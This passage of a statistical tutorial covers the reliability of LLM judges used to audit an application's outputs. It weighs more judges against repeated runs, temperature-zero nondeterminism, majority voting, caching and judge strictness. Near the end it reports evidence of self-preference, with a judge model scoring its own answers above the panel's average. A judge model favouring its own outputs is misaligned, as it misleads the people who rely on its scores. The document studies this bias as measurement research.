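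The number of runs needed rises steeply as the target approaches the ceiling. For the word limit, one judge needs 12 runs to reach 0.85, 32 to reach 0.87 and 165 to reach 0.88. Counts like the last one are also unstable, because they depend on a tiny difference between the target and an estimated ceiling. In one analysis in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the ceiling was 0.804 and a single judge needed 860 questions to reach 0.80. Refitting the same protocol to a slightly smaller, matched set of data lowered the ceiling to 0.798, so no number of questions could reach 0.80. If the formula gives dozens of runs, it is sensible to look for another judge.

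If the target is set for Φ, the auditor replaces σ²ₒⱼ with σ²ⱼ + σ²ₒⱼ in the same formula. For the word limit, one judge then needs six runs to reach 0.80. Tone needs four judges with one run each, which gives 0.82. With three judges the bracket is exactly zero, so no number of runs would reach 0.80.

### More judges or more runs

The table projects both coefficients for several designs, using the invented pilot.

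| Judges × runs | Calls per summary | Word limit Eρ² | Word limit Φ | Tone Eρ² | Tone Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 1 × 10 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 4 × 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

For the word limit, three judges with one run each give more reliable scores than one judge with five runs, and they need only three calls instead of five. Adding judges helps more even though run noise is the main problem with this instruction, because calls to different judges average out both run noise and differences between judges, while repeated calls to the same judge average out only run noise.

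This holds for any set of variance components. If the auditor can afford C calls per summary at equal prices, then nⱼnᵣ = C and the relative error is

σ²ₒⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₑ/C

The second term is the same however the auditor divides the calls between judges and runs, and the first shrinks as the number of judges grows. Using more judges therefore never gives a larger projected error than using more runs, and the two errors are equal only if the judges don't disagree at all about particular summaries. The absolute error also includes a term for strictness, which strengthens the case for more judges because it shrinks as their number grows.

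Kishore finds the same pattern in simulated ratings that also vary the prompt wording. One call has an Eρ² of .74. Running it five times raises this to .78, while calling three models once each raises it to .87. Varying the wording also helps, but four calls reach .88 when split across two wordings and two models, compared with .84 for four wordings given to one model. Repeating every combination of wording and model five times, which increases the calls per response from 12 to 60, adds only .01.

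With one run per judge, the relative error is (σ²ₒⱼ + σ²ₑ)/nⱼ, so for a given number of judges it depends only on the sum of the two components. In the invented data, that sum is a similar fraction of the signal for both instructions. Both therefore need three judges to reach 0.80, even if an auditor wanted a separate number for each instruction type. The pilot's repeated runs don't affect that answer, but they matter when extra judges are unavailable or cost more than extra runs.

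### When more runs are the better choice

The comparison between judges and runs assumes that judges are a random facet. If the client's contract names one judge model, or the auditor has checked one model carefully against human labels, the auditor may only want to know what that judge would say. The judge is then fixed, and its peculiar opinions about particular summaries become part of the universe score:

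Eρ² = (σ²ₒ + σ²ₒⱼ)/(σ²ₒ + σ²ₒⱼ + σ²ₑ/nᵣ)

Two runs are enough for the word limit, with 0.68/(0.68 + 0.15) = 0.82, and one run is enough for tone, with 0.60/(0.60 + 0.05) = 0.92. Φ equals Eρ² here because the strictness of a single fixed judge is a constant. Tone could not be measured reliably enough with one judge before, and one call is enough now because the claim is narrower. The 0.92 means only that this judge would rank the summaries in much the same order if the auditor asked it again, so an auditor who reports it should name the judge.

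Prices can also favour runs. Some providers charge less for input text they have recently processed, which makes a repeat call cheaper than a first call to a different judge. If a repeat call costs p and the first call to a judge costs p + f, then the most efficient number of runs per judge is about

nᵣ = √[(σ²ₑ/σ²ₒⱼ) × (f/p)]

*A standard for test reliability in group research* (Ellis, 2012) uses a formula of the same form to balance recruiting more subjects against giving each one a longer test. Suppose, for illustration, that a repeat call costs a tenth as much as a first call. The formula then gives about 5.8 runs per judge for the word limit and 1.5 for tone. With a budget equal to three first calls, the auditor could use three judges once each or two judges six times each. Two judges now do better for the word limit (0.90 against 0.83), but three still do better for tone (0.83 against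 0.79). At this price, the auditor does need to know the separate components.

Judges also differ in price and quality, which a D-study ignores when it treats judges as a random facet. It projects the effect of adding a typical judge from the pool, but the auditor has to add a particular one. If the judges' errors are independent, averaging in a second judge is worse than using the first judge's score alone when the second judge's error variance is more than three times the first's. The second judge's error variance has to be lower still to improve on a second run of the first judge. For the word limit, a typical judge has an error variance of 0.38, and running it again would help more than adding a judge with an error variance above 0.54.

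*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies how to divide a budget among judges whose prices and per-item variances differ. It points out that a small specialised judge may be more reliable in some domains than an expensive general-purpose model. An auditor with a weak or costly second judge should therefore compare actual configurations instead of counting judges.

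Running every summary the same number of times can also waste calls. The σ²ₑ in the formulas is an average, and a judge may score a 90-word summary identically every time but give varying scores to one of 197 words. In an invented example, 40 of the 50 summaries are easy and have no run noise, while the other ten are difficult and have a run variance of 1.50, which again averages 0.30. Running every summary five times takes 250 calls. Running the easy ones once and the difficult ones five times takes 90 and leaves the same noise. The auditor would need a way to tell which summaries are difficult. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) treats this as a bandit problem, the standard model for deciding where to run the next trial while still learning from earlier ones.

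### The average score of an audit

The calculations so far concern scores for single summaries. An audit report often gives one average for the whole application, such as "3.9 out of 5 for tone". For N summaries, its variance is

σ²ₒ/N + σ²ⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₒⱼ/(N·nⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(N·nⱼ·nᵣ)

and the standard error is the square root. The components have changed roles. Differences between summaries were the signal, but now they are error, because another random draw of 50 summaries would have had a different average. Judge strictness did not affect the ranking at all, and now it is the only term that N does not divide.

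| Design | Total calls | Word limit, standard error | Tone, standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 summaries, one judge, one run | 50 | 0.199 | 0.336 |
| 50 summaries, one judge, ten runs | 500 | 0.185 | 0.335 |
| 500 summaries, one judge, one run | 500 | 0.148 | 0.318 |
| 50 summaries, four judges, one run each | 200 | 0.137 | 0.185 |
| 50 summaries split among four judges, one run | 50 | 0.157 | 0.195 |

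Ten runs instead of one reduce the standard error for tone by 0.001. Using the same 450 extra calls on new summaries reduces it slightly more, but even with unlimited summaries the standard error for one judge would stay above 0.316, the square root of σ²ⱼ. If an auditor is limited to one judge, new summaries are still better than reruns because they reduce both the error from summaries and the run noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key and no judge. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a D-study's allocation of the same budget, which added questions first, then prompt wordings once the questions ran out.

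A D-study can use a different design from the pilot. In the last row of the table, each of the four judges scores only a quarter of the summaries. The average still includes four levels of strictness, so its standard error for tone is 0.195 with a quarter of the calls in the full four-judge design. But strictness now affects the order of the summaries, so a single call has an Eρ² of 0.53 instead of 0.62 for ranking them on tone.

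Auditors commonly calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √N. For one judge's 50 tone scores, that gives about √(0.65/50) = 0.114, which is correct for a claim about the average this judge would give. For a claim about the average competent judges in general would give, the standard error is 0.336, almost three times as large. A standard error based only on reruns of the same 50 summaries would be √(0.05/50) = 0.032, which would make the interval far too narrow for either claim.

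*Hidden Measurement Error* found gaps of a similar size in real data. In its safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for judges and prompt wordings. It also tested the usual 95% intervals from one judge and one wording on matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The intervals performed reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and wording. Using the wider intervals for a claim that covers only the panel used is a milder mistake, since they are too cautious and contain the right value 99% to 100% of the time.

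An auditor who only wants to know whether this month's version scores better than last month's can avoid most of the strictness problem by using the same judge for both. A strict judge lowers both averages without changing the difference between them. The judge may still prefer one version's writing style, and the invented pilot can't estimate that effect because it includes only one version of the application.

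### Where targets come from

A target of 0.80 is a convention. People usually trace such thresholds to a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally, whose recommendations are reviewed in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006). Nunnally accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, to save time and money, and recommended 0.80 for basic research. For important decisions about individual scores, he set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard. Researchers mostly remember the 0.70. Of the 40 articles Lance and colleagues found citing Nunnally for that figure, 26 used it for basic or applied research, for which he recommended a higher threshold.

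Other sources use different reliability thresholds. *A Longitudinal Study on Development and Validation of the Prostate Cancer Scale* counts a scale as reliable when both coefficients exceed 0.6. *Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool*, a study of medical students, set a target of 0.7 and needed six or seven raters to reach it. Stanford AIMS Lab uses 0.90 in its example for AI evaluation. According to Ellis, the main professional standards for educational and psychological testing give no threshold, and copying whatever other researchers accept is circular.

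The choice has a large effect on the invented audit:

| Target Eρ² | Word limit, one judge | Tone, one judge | Word limit, one run per judge | Tone, one run per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 runs | impossible | 2 judges | 2 judges |
| 0.80 | 5 runs | impossible | 3 judges | 3 judges |
| 0.90 | impossible | impossible | 6 judges | 6 judges |
| 0.95 | impossible | impossible | 13 judges | 12 judges |

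If a low score can keep a summary out of an employee's file, Nunnally's reasoning suggests a coefficient of at least 0.90, which a single judge cannot reach on either instruction. Finding six decent judges may be harder than paying for the calls.

Ellis proposes deriving the target reliability from costs. In a study comparing group averages, the efficient reliability is 1 minus the share of the cost that goes on measurement. If measuring takes 10 minutes of an hour-long experiment, the target is 0.83. This approach might suit a comparison of two versions of an application, but Ellis excludes decisions about individuals. It also relies on the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises as a test gets longer. For tone, the formula gives a reliability of 0.76 when the number of calls is doubled. This is correct for adding a second judge, but adding a second run gives only 0.64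 in the D-study when judges are random.

A deeper objection is that a coefficient doesn't show how far off a score might be. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to treat a reliability above .80 or .90 as proof that a test measures individuals precisely, and recommends looking at the standard error instead. The coefficient also depends on how much the summaries differ, as in Zhu's simulations. Suppose the developers improve the application and the word-limit signal falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Five runs of the same judge would then have an Eρ² of 0.68 instead of 0.81, although each score would be as precise as before.

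*Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore favors reporting the smallest difference between two averages that exceeds the measurement error at the 95% level, which is about 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)). In the invented audit, this difference between two summaries is 1.04 points for the word limit with five runs of one judge, and 0.80 points for tone with three judges. Both designs meet the target coefficient of 0.80, but on a five-point scale neither can reliably separate a summary that deserves a 3 from one that deserves a 3.5.

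## What repeated runs show and what they miss

Run-to-run variation in a judge's scores was an assumption in the invented pilot. Several researchers have measured it in real judges, including at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Their figures help an auditor decide how many runs it takes to get a stable verdict from one judge, but they are easy to overinterpret.

### Why a judge at temperature zero can still vary

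A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and at temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score. The same prompt should therefore always produce the same reply, provided the scores are exactly the same each time.

Repeated runs of the same request sometimes give different results. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, fast software changes the order of its additions with the shape of the batch. The token scores for a request can therefore differ in the last digit depending on what other people sent at the same time. This usually makes no difference, but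 if the top two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may change too. A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict could reach a different verdict because of one changed word near the start.

Researchers have confirmed this on models they run themselves. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test that sent one prompt to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, alone and in four different batches. In three of the batches, the reply was the same as when the prompt was sent alone. In the fourth, a batch of eight identical prompts, the reply differed from the 58th token onwards. One prompt is too few to estimate how often this happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with models that always picked the most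 likely token. The accuracy of one reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. Running the same model with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which reduces rounding, almost eliminated the variation.

An auditor who calls a commercial judge twice can't control which other requests the server batches with each call. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that changes in batch size are the main reason identical calls get different replies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises their point that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. The programmer Simon Willison quotes their observation that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably on any kind of chip. The lab also released routines that give the same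 result at any batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building them into SGLang, a program for serving models.

The cause is still unconfirmed for commercial judges, because outsiders can't see the batches or the hardware. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists three possible causes: rounding differences as batch sizes change, load balancing between different generations of hardware, and mixture-of-experts routing, in which a model passes each token to a few of its many sub-networks and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. Ayyagari measured only the effect on verdicts and does not claim to have found the cause.

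An auditor who hosts an open model could use the repeatable routines to reduce the run variance to zero. This would make the audit easier to reproduce, but close calls would remain close even though each would get the same verdict on every run.

### How often verdicts change

Verdict stability is how often repeated runs of one judge return the same verdict. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), earlier studies found it above 95% at temperature zero and as low as 70% at temperature 1.

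Ayyagari tested four judges at temperature zero on three public benchmarks. Ten models each answered the benchmark questions once, and every judge evaluated the same saved answers ten times. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, it gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, averaged over all comparisons. For MT-Bench, it is how often two runs disagree about which of two models leads on a question.

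| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The average disagreement of 5% between runs hides a large difference between easy and difficult cases. Gemini, the study's principal judge, gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, about 40% of the pairs of runs disagreed. One dissenting run in ten would produce only 20% disagreement (9 of the 45 pairs), so most of these comparisons had wider splits, such as eight to two or seven to three. The 40% figure is about the same for all four judges, but they differ in how many comparisons they judge inconsistently. An auditor who runs a judge only once cannot tell which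 comparisons those are.

The figures come from choosing the better of two answers, so they don't transfer directly to an audit that checks a single instruction, such as a word limit or a tone requirement. Gemini also ran with the smallest reasoning budget the platform permits, and Ayyagari could not say whether a larger one would make its verdicts more or less consistent.

### Stable rankings from unstable verdicts

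Despite these flips, Gemini's rankings of the ten models hardly changed. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. This is mostly because the flips average out over many prompts. If every flip is between a win and a loss, a flip rate of 4.94% means that a model's win rate over 500 prompts has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points from run to run.

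Models closer together than that can still swap places. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, and Gemini reversed their order in four of the ten runs. The Sonnet judges changed more, with Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differing in at least 51% of pairs of runs. Even Haiku, which almost never changed a verdict, had a different top five in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth.

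Run noise also affected the rankings less than the choice of prompts did. Ayyagari estimated that, with a fresh sample of prompts, six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking would be too close to call even if the judge had no run noise. Including the run noise did not change that number.

As with a leaderboard, run noise mostly averages out over the summaries when an auditor compares this month's version of the application with last month's. Run noise doesn't average out when the auditor wants to know whether one particular summary should go to a manager.

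### Two versions of one judge

Auditors often fix the version of the judge so that an update can't change the results. Ayyagari's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 shows how much this protects them. The two versions put about 5 of the 45 possible pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard. Rerunning either version reversed about 2 pairs on average, judging by the reported rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. So fixing the version removes a real source of change but leaves a smaller one of the same kind. (Some of the longer Arena-Hard answers were cut off before the end, which may have affected the comparison between versions.)

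The newer version had a lower flip rate than the older one on Arena-Hard but a higher one on MT-Bench. An auditor who moves to a new version therefore needs to estimate the run variance again, and an estimate from one scoring format may not hold for another.

### Taking a majority vote

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the simplest way to use repeated runs is to take the majority. Suppose a judge fails the summary about Dana's late reports on 70% of runs. With five runs, the majority is a fail if at least three of them are:

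0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.84

The terms are the probabilities of five, four and three fails. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, and an odd number of runs avoids ties. The benefit of voting depends heavily on how lopsided the verdicts are to begin with:

| Share of runs with the usual verdict | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
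| 90% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The auditor needs 15 runs to recover the judge's usual verdict with probability 0.95 when the judge gives that verdict 70% of the time, and about 65 runs when the judge gives it 60% of the time. At exactly 50%, there is no usual verdict.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured the benefit of repeated runs on real verdicts. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks in 10 categories, such as coding, ethics and writing. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1. Yagubyan then drew smaller random samples of these runs and checked how often the majority verdict in a sample matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time, three runs matched about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took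 11 runs.

Those are averages over very different tasks. On tasks where fewer than 10% of the runs departed from the usual verdict, three runs were enough for 95%. The other 15 tasks needed 15 runs to reach even 90%, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%. The abstract gives the figure of 15 runs but leaves out that it is for the 90% target. Eleven runs is too many for about half the tasks and too few for the rest. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, so a more ordinary mix would probably need fewer runs.

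Yagubyan suggests screening with five to ten runs and then repeating only the borderline cases. Screening with three runs would save money but miss many of those cases. If a judge's verdicts on a summary split 70–30, three runs all agree 37% of the time, and the auditor would then wrongly treat the summary as settled.

The flip rates in the two studies are not comparable because Yagubyan counts the share of runs that depart from the majority, while Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree. When ten runs split seven to three, the first method gives 30% and the second gives 47%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of the 29 tasks, so the order, rather than run noise, may have caused some of the flips. At temperature zero, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from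 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's systems, but the shuffling may also have contributed if it continued at temperature zero.

A majority vote recovers only the judge's own usual verdict. Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect outcomes", but the study had no human labels, so its only standard was the verdict the same judge returned most often.

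### What more runs cannot show

Repeated runs can agree closely even when another judge or wording would change the scores considerably. Kishore shows this with simulated scores for 120 pieces of writing, in which three models each score every piece five times under each of four wordings. Agreement between runs is between 0.91 and 0.94 for every combination of model and wording, where 1 is perfect. That would pass any usual standard, and Kishore says most studies would stop there. But the Eρ² of a single call is 0.74 once models and wordings count as error.

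Both figures come from the same variance components. The variance between the pieces of writing is 1.089, and run noise is 0.108. Another 0.278 arises because different models and wordings put the pieces in different orders. All five runs of one model under one wording share that last part, so a comparison of runs counts it as signal:

agreement between runs = (1.089 + 0.278)/1.475 = 0.93

Eρ² = 1.089/1.475 = 0.74

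Extra runs shrink only the run noise (0.108), which is why five runs raised Eρ² so little in Kishore's projections, and even unlimited runs would leave it just short of 0.80. Dividing the calls between models and wordings worked better because it also averages out part of the 0.278. Lowering the temperature can also shrink only the run noise. Rerunning one model would also miss differences in strictness between models, which are large enough here to move the average score from 2.41 to 2.97 on a scale from 0 to 5.

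Kishore chose the sizes of these effects, so the simulation shows how the arithmetic works but not how large the gap is in practice. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, measured the gap on real outputs scored from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same output ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being judged. Across three judges from different companies, it was 0.100 to 0.221. A G-study uses variance, the square of the standard deviation, which makes the gap look bigger. The variance between judges was about 5 times the variance between runs for one quality and about 17 times for another. The figures for judges include some run noise, but far too little to account for the difference.

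Yagubyan's results suggest that the wording of the prompt also affects the verdict. On 10 of the tasks, each judge made 20 runs under each of two wordings with the same meaning. The majority verdict differed between wordings in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and judge. Some of these may have been so evenly split that another 20 runs under the same wording would also have changed the majority, so 25% probably overestimates the effect of wording alone.

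The extreme case is a judge whose scores never vary. In a small pilot that Zhu describes, a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave exactly the same scores, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000. Any judge that repeats its scores exactly would get the same coefficient, however bad the scores are, even a program that scored the performance summaries by the alphabetical order of the employees' names.

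Zhu recommends varying the wording of the instruction instead of repeating the call, which lets the auditor measure the effect of wording even when repeated calls give identical scores. In Zhu's simulation of a judge that is consistent under the same wording but reacts to changes in it, the dependability of a single wording averaged 0.865. With only three wordings, though, estimates from individual simulated studies mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so a real study would need more than three wordings.

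### Checking that runs are independent

All the calculations with runs assume that each call produces a new reply. Stored replies broke that assumption in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, which recommends that researchers state whether the route to their judge stores replies. A discount for recently processed input does not break the assumption, because the provider reuses only its processing of the prompt and the model still writes a new reply.

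A cache that works only some of the time is harder to notice. Ayyagari did not disable caching and so treats the flip rates as lower bounds. If the cache served Haiku's replies more often than Sonnet's, it could explain part of the large difference between their flip rates.

In the invented word-limit pilot, suppose one of the three calls for each summary and judge returned a copy of an earlier reply. The estimated run variance would fall from 0.30 to 0.20, which might not look suspicious. The missing 0.10 would be counted as disagreement between judges, raising that estimate from 0.08 to 0.18. The single-judge ceiling would appear to be 0.77, so the auditor would conclude that no number of runs with one judge could reach 0.80, even though five are enough.

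Duplicate reply identifiers in the log are the clearest sign of stored replies. Matching text is weaker evidence at temperature zero, because a steady judge may produce the same reply word for word. A quick test is to send a few summaries twice at temperature 1 and ask for a long explanation each time. If the two explanations for a summary are identical, one is almost certainly a copy.

If the provider offers a setting that turns off stored replies, the auditor should use it. If there is no such setting, Ayyagari suggests starting each prompt with a different meaningless string, so that no two requests are identical. This changes the input slightly, so some of the measured variation may come from the string.

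The pilot should leave the random seed unset or change it for every call, because a fixed seed makes the software repeat the same random choices. It should also use the same temperature as the audit, because run variance at one temperature is a poor guide to run variance at another. Temperature can differ even within one study. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses 0.7 when one judge votes repeatedly but 0.1 when different judges vote together.

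The auditor can also check the finished data by comparing pairs of runs made close together with pairs made hours apart. If the runs are independent, both kinds of pair should disagree about equally often. If the close pairs agree much more, the service may be briefly caching replies, or the judge may have changed during the pilot. The logged identifiers and model versions should help show which happened.

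## How the choice of judge affects the score

The invented pilot separated the judges' general strictness (σ²ⱼ) from their disagreement about particular summaries (σ²ₒⱼ). An auditor can often correct for strictness with simple arithmetic, but addressing disagreement takes more judges, a better rubric or a person to read the summaries.

### Correcting for strictness

In an invented example, judge A gives three summaries tone scores of 5, 4 and 3, and judge B gives them 4, 3 and 2. Adding a point to each of B's scores makes them identical to A's. Judge C gives the same summaries 3, 4 and 5. Its average is the same as A's, but it ranks the summaries in the opposite order, so adding a constant to its scores cannot make them match A's.

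The auditor can estimate each judge's strictness as the difference between that judge's average in the pilot and the average of all the judges. In the invented tone data, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.06 points, while strictness has a standard deviation of 0.32 across judges, so the correction is worth making. Subtracting the estimate from a judge's later scores would raise the dependability (Φ) of a single call from 0.53 to nearly 0.62. The correction can't raise it further because it doesn't remove the judges' disagreement about particular summaries.

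A constant that corrects for a judge's strictness on one type of material may not work on another. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges on two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient on MT-Bench, a set of general questions, but stricter than average on MindEval, a set of simulated mental-health conversations. An auditor should therefore estimate strictness separately for each instruction type. A constant also can't help much with a judge that gives every acceptable summary a 5, because those scores don't show which summaries were better.

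### Reading the cases judges disagree about

When σ²ₒⱼ is large, the auditor should start by reading the summaries with the widest spread of scores. Their scores may all depend on a question the instruction leaves open, such as whether mentioning Dana's late reports counts as criticism. The client can answer that question and the auditor can add the answer to the judge's prompt, but the new prompt then needs its own pilot.

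Disagreement also helps identify which cases need a human reviewer. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, nine people and three LLM judges classified 50 responses to prompts about state institutions. The LLM judges worked under 45 combinations of model, wording and temperature. The judges matched the human majority every time on the third of the responses where their verdicts varied least, 78.6% of the time on the middle third, and 54.6% of the time on the third where their verdicts varied most. Each third has only about 17 responses, so the percentages are rough, but the drop is large.

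### Why strictness matters more in an average

In the invented audit, using more summaries could reduce every source of error in an average except strictness. *Hidden Measurement Error* provides a real example from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three judges marked 141 responses as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five judge prompt wordings and three temperatures. About 94% of the 50,760 verdicts were "safe".

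| Source | Share of variance, one verdict | Draws in the average | Share of variance, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge strictness | about 1% | 3 | 43.8% |
| Response × judge | 44% | 423 | 16.7% |
| Differences between responses | 18% | 141 | 20.8% |
| Wording × judge | about 1% | 15 | 12.4% |

(The two figures of about 1% come from working backwards from the last column.)

Response × judge variation, meaning disagreement between judges about particular responses, is the largest source of variation in a single verdict. Most of it cancels out in the overall safe rate, which averages over 423 response-judge pairs. Differences in strictness cancel out less because there are only three judges. Strictness is therefore the largest source of error in the overall safe rate, even though its standard deviation between judges is only about 2 percentage points.

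The difference between these columns also explains why the paper's figures changed between versions. The April 2026 version reports 43.9% for response × judge, as a share of the variance of one verdict. The latest version reports 43.8% for the judge panel and 16.7% for response × judge, as shares of the variance of the average. The largest figure in each version is about 44% only by coincidence.

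The wording of the prompt affects the score mainly through its interaction with the judge (wording × judge), which accounts for 12.4% of the variance of the average. Wording alone accounts for less than 0.5%. A rewording makes some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these shifts partly cancel across a panel, but they would not cancel for an auditor with one judge. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so they may be more alike than wordings that different auditors would write.

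The cheapest design in the comparison uses one judge, one wording and one run for each of the 141 responses. Using three judges reduces the standard error by 38% at three times the cost. For the same money, using three wordings with one judge would reduce it by only about 19%, based on the variances behind the table. Three judges with three wordings each reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. The full set of five wordings, three judges and eight runs costs 120 times as much as the cheapest design and reduces the standard error by only another 5%.

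These figures depend on the panel, and three judges give only a very rough estimate of how much judges in general differ in strictness. Stronger judges may not agree more. In a check reported in an earlier version of the paper, disagreement about particular items made up 60.6% of the total variance for three frontier models, compared with 23.8% for a panel of mixed strength. A share can rise because the other sources of variance shrink, so the frontier judges didn't necessarily disagree more in absolute terms.

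### Rotating the judges

Running every judge on every output multiplies the number of judge calls by the number of judges. CyclicJudge avoids this by rotating the judges, so the first judge scores the first output, the second judge scores the second, and so on. After the last judge, the rotation starts again with the first.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on 80 MT-Bench questions and 50 MindEval scenarios. Five models each wrote ten answers to every MT-Bench question and held five conversations for every MindEval scenario. The same five models then judged everything. For each model that they evaluated, the researchers divided the scores into parts:

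X = μ + scenario + answer + judge + residual

Here μ is the average score the whole panel would give the model. The scenario part reflects how well the model does on different scenarios, and the answer part reflects how much its answers vary when it repeats a scenario. The judge part is each judge's strictness relative to the panel's average, so the five judge parts add up to zero. The residual contains run noise and all the interactions.

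| Benchmark | Model evaluated | Scenario | Answer | Judge | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1–10) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |
| MindEval (1–5) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.523 | 0.159 |
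| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.280 | 0.069 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.021 | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.207 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.150 | 0.103 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.155 | 0.061 |

On MT-Bench, judge variance is never the largest component of a single score's variance. But if one judge scores one answer to each of the 80 questions, averaging shrinks every component except judge variance, which then makes up more than 94% of the variance of a model's average score.

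The judge column includes both the judges' general strictness and their disagreement about the particular model, because the researchers fitted each evaluated model separately. The published averages allow the two to be separated on MT-Bench, where about three-fifths of the judge variance is strictness towards all five models and two-fifths is disagreement about which models are better. Qwen, the weakest judge, gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02, while GPT-5.2's averages ranged from 6.09 to 8.67. Shifting Qwen's scores by a constant would not widen that range, so they would still be less informative than GPT-5.2's.

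Zhu and colleagues also note that Qwen tied for first place under its own judging, although the panel ranked it last. They consider this consistent with self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. But a judge that hardly distinguishes between models could easily produce the same tie. The evidence of self-preference is stronger for Claude, which on MindEval scored itself 0.41 points above the panel's average and each of the other four models below the panel's average. An auditor should probably avoid judging an application with the model that powers it.

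### Why the rotation works

Suppose a panel has four judges who differ in strictness, so that their scores differ from the panel's average by +0.4, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 points (again invented). If each judge scores 12 of 48 summaries, these differences cancel out in the overall average. An auditor who used only the fourth judge for all 48 would make the same number of calls but get an average that is 0.3 points too low.

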